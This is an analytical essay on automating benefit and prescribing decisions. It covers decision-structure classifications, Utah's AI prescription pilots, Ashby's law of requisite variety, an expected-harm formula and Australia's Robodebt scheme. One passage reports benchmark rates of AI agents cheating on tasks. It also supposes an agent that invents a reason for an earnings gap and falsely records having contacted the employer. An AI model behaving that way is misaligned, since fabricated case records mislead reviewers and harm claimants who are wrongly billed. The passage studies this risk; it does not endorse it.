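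Murray and colleagues consider how each form affects a routine's response to feedback. In the agency, an arresting rule would repeat the date error until somebody rewrote the rule. A model that developers retrain on closed cases might learn the error, because claimants who paid £150 without objecting would enter the new training data as confirmed overpayments. The model would then score similar claimants higher.

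This classification separates automatic letters, which are "arresting", from the agent, which is closest to "automating". But if people wrote the matching rules, it classes both investigation and approval as "assisting", even though only one of the two caseworkers rings the employer. It also counts a protocol as developed by technology even when developers chose the training cases and the outcome to predict. And it doesn't distinguish an "arresting" system with a good appeals service from one with no appeals.

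### Delegated, sequential and aggregated decisions

Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, classify decisions by how human and machine judgements combine. An organisation can leave the decision entirely to software, have people and software judge in sequence, or collect their judgements separately and aggregate them.

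In a sequence, either the software or the person can go first, and whichever does limits what the other can correct. When the software goes first, it might flag 5 per cent of files for a caseworker to examine. She can clear a claimant it flagged wrongly, but she never sees the files it wrongly passed over. When the person goes first, she might list three possible explanations for a gap in earnings and have the software test each one against the payroll data. The software then cannot find an explanation she did not think of.

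In an aggregated structure, the caseworker and the software might each estimate a figure and the agency might average the two. If their errors are equally large and independent, averaging reduces the typical error by about 29 per cent. More generally, if each estimate's error has variance σ² and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

If the two estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error by only 5 per cent. A caseworker who sees the software's figure before making her own estimate can therefore remove most of the benefit. Averaging is also unsuitable for some questions. It may improve a forecast of next month's claims, but if the caseworker finds that a claimant owes nothing and the software calculates £150, a debt of £75 is wrong whichever of them is right.

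Shrestha and colleagues choose between the structures by comparing people and AI on five factors: how precisely the possible answers can be specified, whether people can follow the reasoning, how many alternatives there are, how fast the decision must be, and whether the same case must always get the same answer. Recalculating an entitlement is a precisely specified task that must give the same result each time, which favours delegation. Finding the reason for a gap in earnings is more open-ended, and the claimant will want an explanation she can follow. AI agents can work on loosely specified problems, which weakens part of this comparison, but they do not necessarily give the same answer twice.

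This scheme also groups investigation and approval together, as sequences in which software goes first. It treats both automatic letters and the agent as delegation. The list of parts is more useful than any of the three classifications for dividing up a real decision, although it is longer and can't be summed up in a label. The classifications are better for focusing on one thing at a time, such as the caseworker's workload or the source of the rule.

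None of the three covers in much detail who sets the terms of the arrangement. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its classification for governments. It distinguishes governing through algorithms (as tools), by them (with people supervising) and with them (as partners) from the governance of algorithms, which concerns the rules for the whole relationship. The paper's example is a Canadian directive that requires agencies to assess an automated system's potential effects on people's rights.

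### Grading the authority of AI agents

An agent can have a different amount of authority for each task, and it may use more or less of that authority. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as the decisions an agent may make and autonomy as how independently it makes them in practice. Suppose two agents are both allowed to settle debts of up to £200. One consults a caseworker in half its cases and the other in one in fifty. They have the same authority, but the second has far more autonomy.

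The tiers of permission that Arora and colleagues proposed would not distinguish these two agents, but a log of their questions would show the difference. If a supplier updates the underlying model and the agent then sends caseworkers fewer questions, they will lose influence over the debts even though no manager has changed a permission.

Trumpler and colleagues object that existing scales sort agents into a few classes, depend on the assessor's judgement and cannot track an agent over its working life. They instead score each task on how far the user delegates to the agent, consults with it and collaborates with it. They also adapt earlier scales to show how an agent's responsibility can grow. At the lowest level, the agent only carries out tasks, such as sending a letter that a caseworker wrote. At the next, it can create the tasks itself, for instance by deciding to request March's payslip.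 Above that, it breaks a goal into smaller ones, and at the highest levels it interprets the goal.

People still own the goal at every level, but the agent has a lot of room to interpret it. An agent whose goal is to "resolve earnings discrepancies" might count a case as resolved once the claimant has paid, whether or not she owed the money.

The researchers tested their score in a simulated beer distribution game, in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. Overall, autonomy was only weakly related to costs. More autonomy helped companies near the factory end of the chain and harmed those near the customer. Because the effect depended on the agent's position in the chain, the result is evidence against treating an autonomy score as a measure of either danger or ability. It doesn't show how much authority a benefits agency should grant to software.

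### Utah's prescribing pilot

An organisation can also plan for a configuration to change. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can arrange for a company to be temporarily exempt from particular state rules, partly to learn whether the rules need updating. Under one such agreement, an app from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments to adults. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the service has three stages of physician review.

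ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

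Much of the configuration stays the same in every stage. The software gathers facial images and structured clinical data, and it can select only from treatments that people approved in advance. It does not offer oral medicines or treat severe acne. After the first stage, the software chooses the treatment without needing the physician's agreement. The physician can only correct its choice afterwards, and in the third stage only for patients in the sample.

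Responsibility does not move in the same way. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in Utah's pilots goes out under the licence of an overseeing physician. By the third stage, that physician may never have seen the patient's file. The office's 2026 agreement with Nolla makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and all parties must sign any change to its protocol. Federal rules may also apply. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

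### Evidence for each step

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and that software typically has to reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before review is reduced. Reaching the hundredth patient is therefore not in itself a reason for a physician to stop approving prescriptions.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases. The disagreements, fewer than four in every 100 cases, might concern a choice between two similar creams or a rash that was not acne, so a regulator needs to know how serious they were. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the clinicians saw the recommendation first. Some physicians could instead prescribe from the same images and data without seeing it. Even then, a poor photograph could mislead both the physician and the software,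 so someone should also check later whether the patients' skin improved.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, illustrates how much an agreement rate depends on the review procedure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician looked at the case. The first or second physician found renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

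The second review could only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the approvals. If a second physician had reread those too and queried just 5 per cent of them, both physicians would have approved about 86 of every 100 recommendations. The sample was small, and the 91 per cent is the more informative number.

The evidence also has to cover each type of case. Doctronic's pilot began with 192 drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The first phase would have averaged little more than one patient per drug, so results for common drugs could have ended real-time review for rare ones. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance.

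Wrong refusals also need to be counted. In Nolla's third stage, physicians review a sample of the prescriptions that the software issued, so this review would miss patients whom the software wrongly turned away. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), to which the state's licensing division is also a party, requires monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the software's denials and acceptances, and on complaints and harm to patients.

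Moving from full review to sampling requires evidence about rare errors, and small numbers provide little. If physicians find no serious error in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate *e* that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent level solves

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 100 cases, *e* is about 3 per cent. For 500 it is about 0.6 per cent, which would still mean 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. Both figures assume that the reviewers recognise every error they see and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

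Sampling then has to catch the errors that earlier stages missed. Suppose the software issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and a physician reviews 20 at random. The physician has about a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one error each week. On average, it would take more than five weeks to find the first one, by which time the software would have issued about ten wrong prescriptions. A larger sample would shorten the delay, and so would selecting unusual cases for review, provided some of the sample remained random.

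A plan for loosening review should also specify when to tighten it again. In Utah, a pilot that misses a benchmark can't advance, and the state can end an agreement at any time. A return to prior approval would be a sensible intermediate step after a model update, an addition to the treatment list or a rise in complaints. The company has a commercial reason to resist this, since physicians' time is expensive for a service that costs a few dollars a month. Utah's medical board has raised concerns about supervision of the prescribing pilots.

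The amount of evidence needed depends partly on whether someone can undo a mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to reverse. A patient can usually stop using an unsuitable cream when a physician spots the error the next day. A benefits agency that reviewed its letters daily could withdraw a wrong £150 debt almost as quickly, but if it checked only a weekly sample, many claimants would have paid before the check.

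## Why removing people from decisions can raise risk

Some researchers in the sociotechnical tradition argue that sending debt letters automatically can increase mistakes, even though it saves wages and a program doesn't get tired and applies a rule the same way every time. If caseworkers have been sorting out cases that the software cannot tell apart, removing them lets the software's errors through and also removes the people most likely to notice those errors. The argument rests on a theorem about regulation, which is sound, and on several claims about how organisations behave, which are open to dispute.

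### The law of requisite variety

The theorem comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of regulation and control in machines, organisms and societies. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) describes regulation as a two-player game that uses a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell contains an outcome. One player picks a row, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column, aiming for a particular outcome. In a benefits agency, the disturbances are the different reasons for a gap in a claimant's earnings records, and the target outcome is that the claimant ends up owing the correct amount.

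Now suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, one response never has the same result for two different disturbances. Each column can then supply the target outcome for only one row, so a regulator with *R* responses can hit the target for at most *R* disturbances. It must accept a second outcome for some of the rest, and that outcome also covers at most *R* of them. With *D* disturbances, the number of different outcomes is therefore at least

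*D*/*R*.

Under the law of requisite variety, only more variety in the responses can reduce the minimum variety in the outcomes. Variety here means the number of distinguishable possibilities.

Suppose there are 12 kinds of earnings gap and the software has three responses: close the case, demand the calculated debt, or suspend the claimant's benefit. The cases must then end in at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. Only one outcome is correct, so at most three kinds of case end with the claimant owing the right amount. The other nine end in errors, such as a debt that is too large, a debt that is too small, or a suspension of someone who owes nothing. If caseworkers add nine responses, such as correcting a pay date or merging two records of the same job, the minimum number of outcomes falls to 12/12 = 1, and every case could end with the claimant owing the right amount.

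The assumption that an outcome appears only once in a column is often too strict. For example, closing the case is the right response for every claimant who owes nothing, whatever caused the gap. Ashby gives a second version of the law, in which an outcome may appear up to *k* times in a column and the minimum number of outcomes is *D*/(*kR*). If each of the three software responses could settle four kinds of case correctly, the minimum would be one, and the law would no longer be a reason to keep the caseworkers.

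One of Ashby's exercises illustrates both the relaxed version and its limits. A butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. The first drinks only sherry or wine, the second only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks, gin and sherry, are enough for the three possible guests because sherry suits both the first and the third. The whisky gives the butler a third response, but none of the guests drinks it.

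Having a variety of responses is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The responses must suit the disturbances, and the regulator must be able to tell which disturbance it faces. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. So a caseworker gains little from having all 12 responses if the screen leaves out the dates of the work.

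A controller can work with less variety than its surroundings, although people often state the law as if it could not. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, point out that buffering can absorb disturbances without any response. If the agency ignores all gaps below £50, for example, it needs no decision about thousands of rounding errors. Heylighen and Joslyn also describe a bacterium that can only move about at random more or less often, yet copes with a complicated environment because it can keep trying until conditions improve. A benefits agency could let a program request a payslip repeatedly until it received a legible one, but it could not reasonably find the right debt by sending a claimant one wrong letter after another.

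Because the law is a mathematical result about tables, no new machine can refute it, but it cannot establish how many kinds of case an agency receives or how many of them its software can distinguish. The simple count also gives rare and common cases equal weight. If three of the 12 kinds made up 97 per cent of all gaps, software with three well-chosen responses could be right 97 per cent of the time.

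### The argument from variety to risk

To get from the law to the conclusion that removing people raises risk, one needs five further premises:

1. Cases differ in more ways than the software can represent.
2. Staff had been dealing with the cases that did not fit.
3. Removing the staff also removes the checks they made while working.
4. Software makes decisions cheap, so the organisation makes many more of them.
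5. Managers discount the warnings that follow.

Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, explain why people end up handling awkward cases. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied French organisations that tried to control all their work through rules. In a state-owned industrial monopoly, the rules could not specify how to handle machine breakdowns, and only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines. These workers could therefore decide how and when to make repairs, which gave them considerable power in an organisation designed to leave its staff very little.

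Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that algorithms redistribute discretion in a similar way. The rule-based and predictive systems they discuss cannot revise their own criteria when an unfamiliar case arrives, although developers can fit a model to very complicated data and retrain it after a mistake. Somebody else therefore has to deal with the unfamiliar case. On this account, an agency that removes its caseworkers still has uncertain cases and passes them to appeals officers or to the claimants themselves. Claimants usually have the least information about how the agency calculated their debts.

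Caseworkers also detect errors as a by-product of their work. A call to an employer to settle one case may reveal that the payroll data are wrong for everyone who works there. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) notes that biases in rule-based systems stay hidden unless someone systematically reviews the outcomes. Caseworkers don't do this systematically, but an agency with no other review would lose an important check by removing them.

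Removing people from decisions can increase the number made, because each one costs less. A caseworker who can investigate ten possible debts a week will start with those most likely to be real. When an automated letter costs a few pence, managers have a reason to pursue weaker cases too, so the error rate may rise along with the number of decisions.

Managers may be slow to respond because the savings appear in this year's budget, while the damage is spread across complaints, appeals and financial losses to people outside the organisation. Some of these losses are even counted as gains, since a claimant who pays £150 that she does not owe adds £150 to the debts recovered. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the pursuit of welfare debts, ran for more than three years despite public warnings.

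### An insurer and a naval headquarters

*The Icarus Paradox* (Drummond, 2008) is often cited as evidence that a system can harm the organisation that installed it. It describes an insurance company that automated its claims processing. The system simplified the clerks' jobs and processed simple claims faster, so productivity rose at first. But it could not handle complex claims, and managers had reduced human oversight in a way that made it hard for staff to check their own work. In the long run, costs rose and customers became less satisfied.

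The title refers to Icarus, whose wax wings let him fly but melted when he flew too close to the sun. Drummond argues that systems become destructive because of the same qualities that attract organisations to them. Standardisation, for example, would make simple claims quick to process but leave less room to treat unusual ones differently. Drummond concludes that computer systems are "efficient only to a point", and that organisations may need to put more effort into developing people for complex tasks. The study leaves it to further research to establish where that point lies.

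The insurer fits the argument well, except that its clerks stayed. They still processed claims but had less opportunity to correct them. An organisation can therefore lose the benefit of human judgement without dismissing anyone, as the example of the clerk given one minute to approve each case also shows.

*Socially self-destructing Systems* (Land and Baskerville, 2004) describes an electronic briefing system at a naval command headquarters. The deputies had communicated in intricate ways that the system did not capture. After it was introduced, parts of the organisation's structure gradually began to break down, which nobody had intended. The researchers thought that if the system had survived, it might have destroyed the whole structure.

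This case supports the claim that software can convey less than the human exchanges it replaces. In a briefing meeting, a deputy may notice that a colleague is worried, or the group may settle who will deal with a problem, and the written briefing may record neither. The case is weaker evidence about decisions, because the system replaced a way of communicating and did not choose between options. The collapse of the whole headquarters is also conjecture, since it did not happen.

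Each study covers a single organisation, which the researchers chose because something had gone wrong there. In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska makes this objection to Dariusz Jemielniak's broader argument that AI systematically erodes the rationality of organisations. Przegalinska accepts that the failures he cites are real and serious, but argues that they establish what designers and managers must do better, since expert panels and financial models have documented failures too. The same applies to the studies of the insurer and the headquarters, which show how automation can cause damage but not how often it does.

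### Expected harm

Whether automation raises or lowers risk in a particular case depends on four quantities. The expected harm over a year is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*,

where *N* is the number of decisions, *p* is the proportion that are wrong, *d* is the proportion of those errors that someone catches in time, and *L* is the average loss from an error that nobody catches. "In time" means before the claimant suffers the loss. Cases that the software cannot represent raise *p*, the loss of caseworkers' checks lowers *d*, and cheap decisions raise *N*.

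The table applies the formula to two tasks in the benefits agency, using invented figures. One is deciding whether a claimant with an earnings gap owes money. The other is recalculating every claimant's payment after the yearly change in benefit rates.

| | Earnings gaps, caseworkers | Earnings gaps, software alone | Yearly recalculation, by hand | Yearly recalculation, software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
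| Decisions (*N*) | 10,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Error rate (*p*) | 8% | 4% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Caught in time (*d*) | 75% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Loss per error (*L*) | £200 | £200 | £40 | £40 |
| Errors nobody catches | 200 | 6,400 | 3,000 | 180 |
| Expected harm | £40,000 | £1,280,000 | £120,000 | £7,200 |

For earnings gaps, full automation multiplies the expected harm by 32, even though the software makes half as many errors per case. This is because it makes 20 times as many decisions, and weaker detection leaves 1.6 times as many uncaught errors per case. The caseworkers make errors in 8 per cent of cases, but all except 2 per cent are caught. The software makes errors in 4 per cent of cases, and 3.2 per cent go uncaught. With a fifth of its errors caught, the software would need an error rate below 2.5 per cent to do less harm per case than the caseworkers, and a rate of about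 one in 800 to do no more harm in total at 20 times the volume.

Automating the yearly recalculation, by contrast, reduces expected harm by 94 per cent. The agency has to recalculate every payment anyway, so automation does not increase the volume. The agency's records already contain the details that differ between cases, such as the claimant's age and rent. Detection gets much worse without the clerks, but there are far fewer errors to detect. Keeping clerks on this task for the sake of human judgement would impose 2,820 extra errors on claimants each year.

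The formula leaves out the benefits of a decision. Some of the 190,000 additional earnings gaps are real debts, so a fair comparison would include the money recovered and the debts that caseworkers never had time to find. Using an average loss also leaves out differences between people, since losing £200 is an inconvenience to someone with savings but may mean missed rent for someone without any.

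### One faulty rule

Expected harm is an average, so it also does not show whether errors occur separately or all at once. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year with an error rate of 1 per cent. If caseworkers make their mistakes independently, the agency will average 100 errors a year, and most years will have between 80 and 120. Now suppose the agency instead applies one rule to every case, with a 1 per cent chance each year that the rule is wrong and produces 10,000 errors. The expected number of errors is still 100 a year, but 99 years out of 100 will have none.

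Most software falls between these extremes. If any two decisions have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the number of errors is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

If errors are independent, the number of errors a year typically varies by about 10 in this example. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that to about 100. When *N* is large, a slight tendency for decisions to go wrong together increases this variation more than one would guess from a handful of files.

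Many errors at once can overwhelm the people who are supposed to correct them. An appeals office that reopens 50 cases a week can handle 100 errors spread over a year, but if 10,000 claimants appeal at once, the last of them waits almost four years. The proportion of errors caught in time falls when errors are most numerous, so the harm exceeds what the formula gives with *d* held at its usual value.

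Correlated errors have the advantage of being easier to undo. Once someone discovers that a rule has processed payment dates incorrectly, the agency can identify every affected claimant and cancel all the debts together, whereas it would have to find twenty caseworkers' separate mistakes one by one. How much this helps depends on how soon someone discovers the fault. People also make correlated errors, for example when a whole office follows a training manual that misstates the law.

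### People are also inconsistent

It is easy to overstate how well staff had been handling the difficult cases. Przegalinska objects that critics of AI compare it with idealised human judgement. In practice, bureaucratic categories can suppress employees' sensitivity to context, standard procedures can limit how flexibly they interpret a case, and superiors may overrule the most experienced people. A caseworker who could ring the employer may never do so because she is judged on how many files she closes.

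Inconsistency is a more specific problem, and the law of requisite variety accounts for it. Ashby also proved the law using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that takes into account how often each possibility occurs. Its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely results has two. Under an assumption equivalent to the one about columns, the entropy of the outcomes is at least

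*H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) − *H*(*R*),

where *H*(*D*) is the entropy of the disturbances and *H*(*R*) that of the responses. The middle term, *H*(*R*|*D*), is the uncertainty that remains about the response when one already knows the disturbance. It is zero if everyone treats the same kind of case in the same way, and it grows as they become less consistent.

Twelve equally common kinds of case have an entropy of about 3.6 bits. Software that uses three responses equally often, and always treats the same kind of case alike, leaves at least 2 bits of entropy in the outcomes, equivalent to the four outcomes in the earlier count. Caseworkers who match 12 responses perfectly to the 12 kinds could reduce this to zero. If they instead choose at random between two responses for each kind of case, while using all 12 equally often overall, at least 1 bit remains. If they choose at random among four,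 at least 2 bits remain, the same minimum as with the software, so the extra responses have not benefited claimants.

People's flexibility reduces risk only to the extent that their decisions follow differences between cases. If the result depends on which caseworker opens the file, the staff are a source of unwanted variation. An agency can test for this by giving the same files to several caseworkers who cannot see one another's answers. The accuracy of people and algorithms varies a great deal between tasks, so a general ranking would not show which is more accurate at this one.

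### The reviewer may have caught little

The harm from removing people depends on how many errors they were catching. Suppose a clerk with a minute per case notices 5 per cent of the software's errors. Without her, the share that gets through rises from 95 to 100 per cent, so the harm increases by about a twentieth. The agency might prevent more harm by spending her wages on a telephone line for claimants. But removing caseworkers who catch 75 per cent of errors would multiply the harm by four if nothing replaced their checks.

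An agency can also detect errors without involving a person in every decision. It can investigate a random sample in full, or add cases with known answers to the software's queue. Przegalinska argues that algorithms can even make an organisation better at examining itself, because they make patterns of decisions visible and comparable in a way that individual discretion does not. An auditor can rerun last year's rule on last year's files, which is not possible with the judgement of last year's caseworkers.

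But rerunning the rule only helps if the auditor can recognise a wrong answer. If every file contains the date of payment and none contains the dates of the work, the software's results will look perfectly consistent. Someone has to get information from outside the system, as the caseworker did when she rang the employer. A check that replaces her therefore has to collect new evidence, because a dashboard built from the same database would miss the error she used to find.

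### Reducing the variety of cases

An organisation that has too few responses for the cases it faces can try to reduce the variety of cases. Ashby contrasted a fencer without armour, who watches his opponent and parries each thrust with a suitable movement, with a tortoise, whose shell reduces the effect of all sorts of blows and bites to very little. Caseworkers are like the fencer, but the agency could get something more like a shell by requiring employers to report when people did the work as well as when they were paid, which would prevent the misdated £150 debt.

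In one version of this strategy, which researchers call envelopment, an organisation restricts an algorithm's inputs, tasks and surroundings to what the algorithm can handle. This is often better than having a large staff correct the same fault. The new reporting rule would help every claimant, including those who would have paid without objecting.

Restricting the cases the software accepts does not necessarily restrict the cases that occur. Some claimants have three employers, are paid in cash, or worked for a company that has since closed. If the online form rejects their records, the software will produce fewer wrong answers, but those claimants will still need a decision. The agency has reduced the variety only if somebody deals with the excluded cases or the change in reporting stops them from occurring. It cannot tell from a low error rate among the accepted cases whether either has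 happened.

### Software that can handle more kinds of case

The assumption that cases vary more than software can handle was safer in 2004 or 2008 than it is now. An AI agent can read an unusual payslip, write to the employer and compose an explanation for one claimant. It has far more than three possible responses, and nobody has to list them in advance, so the number of responses is no longer much of a constraint.

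METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The length that models can handle has grown rapidly, so it is unreasonable to assume that software can do only the routine part of a caseworker's job.

The tasks mostly involve software, though, and a 50% success rate would be far too low for sending out debt notices. Tasks with checkable answers are also easier to train for and to test. The reason for an earnings gap may depend on a conversation that nobody wrote down, and an agent without access to the employer would lack that information.

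An agent may also have a suitable response and not use it. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The rates for benefits work could be quite different, but the models differ so much that "an AI agent" is not a useful category for estimating risk.

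Cheating affects two terms of the formula, the error rate and the chance of detection. An agent told to resolve discrepancies might invent a plausible reason for a gap and close the case. The file would then look complete, so a reviewer who read only the file would be less likely to catch the error. A fixed rule can be badly wrong, but it does not falsely report having rung the employer. More capable software thus weakens the argument's claim about variety and makes its claim about detection more important.

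### Volume and warnings

Organisations choose how many decisions to make. An agency that buys matching software could keep investigating 10,000 gaps a year and use the caseworkers' extra time to investigate each one more thoroughly. It could also search the same records for claimants it had underpaid, and making more decisions would then reduce hardship. The premise about volume is a prediction that when decisions take less work, managers will make more of the profitable kind. That is plausible for an agency with a savings target, but less so for one whose managers answer for the number of successful appeals.

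Organisations also ignore warnings when people make the decisions, and an agency staffed entirely by people could wrongly pursue debts for years. Przegalinska cites Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which an organisation's routines kept people from seeing that something was going wrong. She also cites Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who found that organisations commonly respond to errors by changing what they do without questioning their norms.

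Automation can still make the problem worse. Caseworkers who see the same employer's name every week have a reason to complain, and a manager may have to listen because she needs them to do the work. Once the caseworkers have left, the complaints come from claimants, who do not know about one another. In one of Crozier's cases, as Pääkkönen and colleagues recount it, a Parisian clerical agency could respond to surges in demand only by enforcing its rules more strictly, which lowered morale further. A benefits agency under pressure might similarly shorten the deadline for objections, and so catch fewer errors at a time when it is making more.

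### When the argument holds

Taking people out of a decision raises expected harm when *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* is larger without them. The sociotechnical argument explains such an increase only if four conditions hold. First, the cases differ in ways that affect the right answer and that the software either cannot identify or does not act on. Second, the people had been finding these differences and had enough real authority to change the result. Third, nothing else, such as a better reporting form or an audit with fresh evidence, has taken over their role. Fourth, any improvement in the software's accuracy is too small to offset the weaker detection and larger volume.

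Harm can rise even when managers take warnings seriously. Their agency could still send out 6,400 incorrect debt notices in its first year. How the managers respond determines whether it sends as many in the second year, and whether the people wrongly billed in the first get their money back.

These conditions apply to particular kinds of case, so they seldom justify keeping or removing a whole department. The agency might let software settle gaps where the employer has reported the dates of work, and leave the rest to caseworkers. Because the caseworkers would then get only the difficult files, the agency would need to allow them more time for each one and watch for a loss of skill as they stop seeing ordinary cases.

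Before removing anyone, the agency could run the software alongside its caseworkers for a few months without sending the software's letters. The caseworkers would reach their own findings before seeing the software's figures, and a third person would investigate the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. If most of the software's errors came from misdated pay, changing the reporting form would probably do more good than a permanent team of reviewers. If the errors had dozens of causes, and caseworkers found most of them by talking to someone, the case for keeping the caseworkers would be strong. The agency could not learn from this trial how many claimants would object to a wrong letter, because none of them would receive one. To find out, it would have to send a small number of real letters and wait to collect any money until someone had checked them.

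## Robodebt: welfare debts decided without caseworkers

In May and June 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services tested a new way of recovering welfare overpayments on 2,600 people. About 60 per cent did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That was far more than officials had assumed when estimating the measure's savings. The department still went ahead, and by late January 2017 its online system had raised debts against almost 100,000 people by averaging their earnings, a method the department's own analysis had found nearly always inaccurate.

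The scheme, which Australians called Robodebt, ran in several versions until November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts on averaged earnings alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, later made 57 recommendations. We can use its account to examine whether the harm came from removing caseworkers, as the sociotechnical argument would suggest, or from something else.

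### What caseworkers had checked

The department paid benefits according to what people said they had earned each fortnight. For years it had compared these declarations with the annual earnings that employers reported to the tax office. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a mismatch used to start an inquiry. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the gap, the officer used legal powers to get more precise pay details from the employer. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these steps.

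The department changed the evidence it required before it changed who did the work. In July 2015 it began a staff-run programme that relied on the tax office's figure whenever a recipient did not respond. The online system followed on 11 July 2016.

| | Reviews before July 2015 | Staff-run programme, from July 2015 | Online system, from July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what handled the discrepancy | Compliance officer | Compliance officer | Software |
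| Who had to explain it | Officer, with help from recipient and employer | Recipient | Recipient, online |
| What happened if the recipient did not respond | Officer asked the employer for details | Staff averaged the tax office's figure | Software averaged the tax office's figure |
| How often the department used averaging | Seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement | Far more often | In about three-quarters of cases by January 2017 |

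In the online version, the software sent a letter telling the recipient to go to a website and confirm or correct the employer's figure. If the recipient did not reply, or could not disprove the figure, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. Wherever the average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment and could add a 10 per cent penalty. The department recovered the money from current benefits or through repayment plans, and could use debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

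People who replied could end up owing as much as those who did not. Many logged on, saw that the employer and the total for the year were correct, and confirmed them. Nothing warned them that the software would then spread that total over fortnights in which they had not worked.

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to people badly placed to meet it. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful, and former employees, unlike the department, had no power to demand records from them. Officials had also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

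The department had previously reviewed 20,000 files a year. It planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, about 39 times as many, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week. The extra cases were also likely to be weaker, because staff had already examined the most suspicious files from the years under review. The commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money there was to find.

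### How averaging produces a false debt

Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 that fortnight. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses his job. He has no income for the other 13 fortnights of the year and claims the benefit throughout. He receives $6,500 and is entitled to all of it, so he owes nothing.

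His employer reports $26,000 for the year. Divided by 26, that is $1,000 a fortnight. If the software treats this as his income while he was claiming, it reduces his entitlement each fortnight by

0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450.

The system therefore calculates that he should have received $50 a fortnight, $450 less than he was paid. Over 13 fortnights, the alleged debt is 13 × $450 = $5,850. A 10 per cent penalty raises the demand to $6,435, nearly everything he received while out of work.

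The arithmetic is correct, but the result is wrong because the software counts money he earned while working as income he had while unemployed. If his employer had reported the exact dates of the job, averaging within those dates would have produced no debt. Averaging would also have been accurate for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. In Austaxpolicy, an expert who reported to the commission explained that steady earnings were unlikely among the many recipients without standard full-time work. Students were especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

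Averaging can also miss a real debt. A woman who claims all year and earns $200 every second fortnight averages $100 a fortnight, which would not reduce her benefit. Her actual earnings should reduce it by $50 in each of 13 fortnights. If she declared none of them, she owes $650, but averaging would show no debt. The department told the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government agencies, that it had not modelled how often the system would overstate or understate debts.

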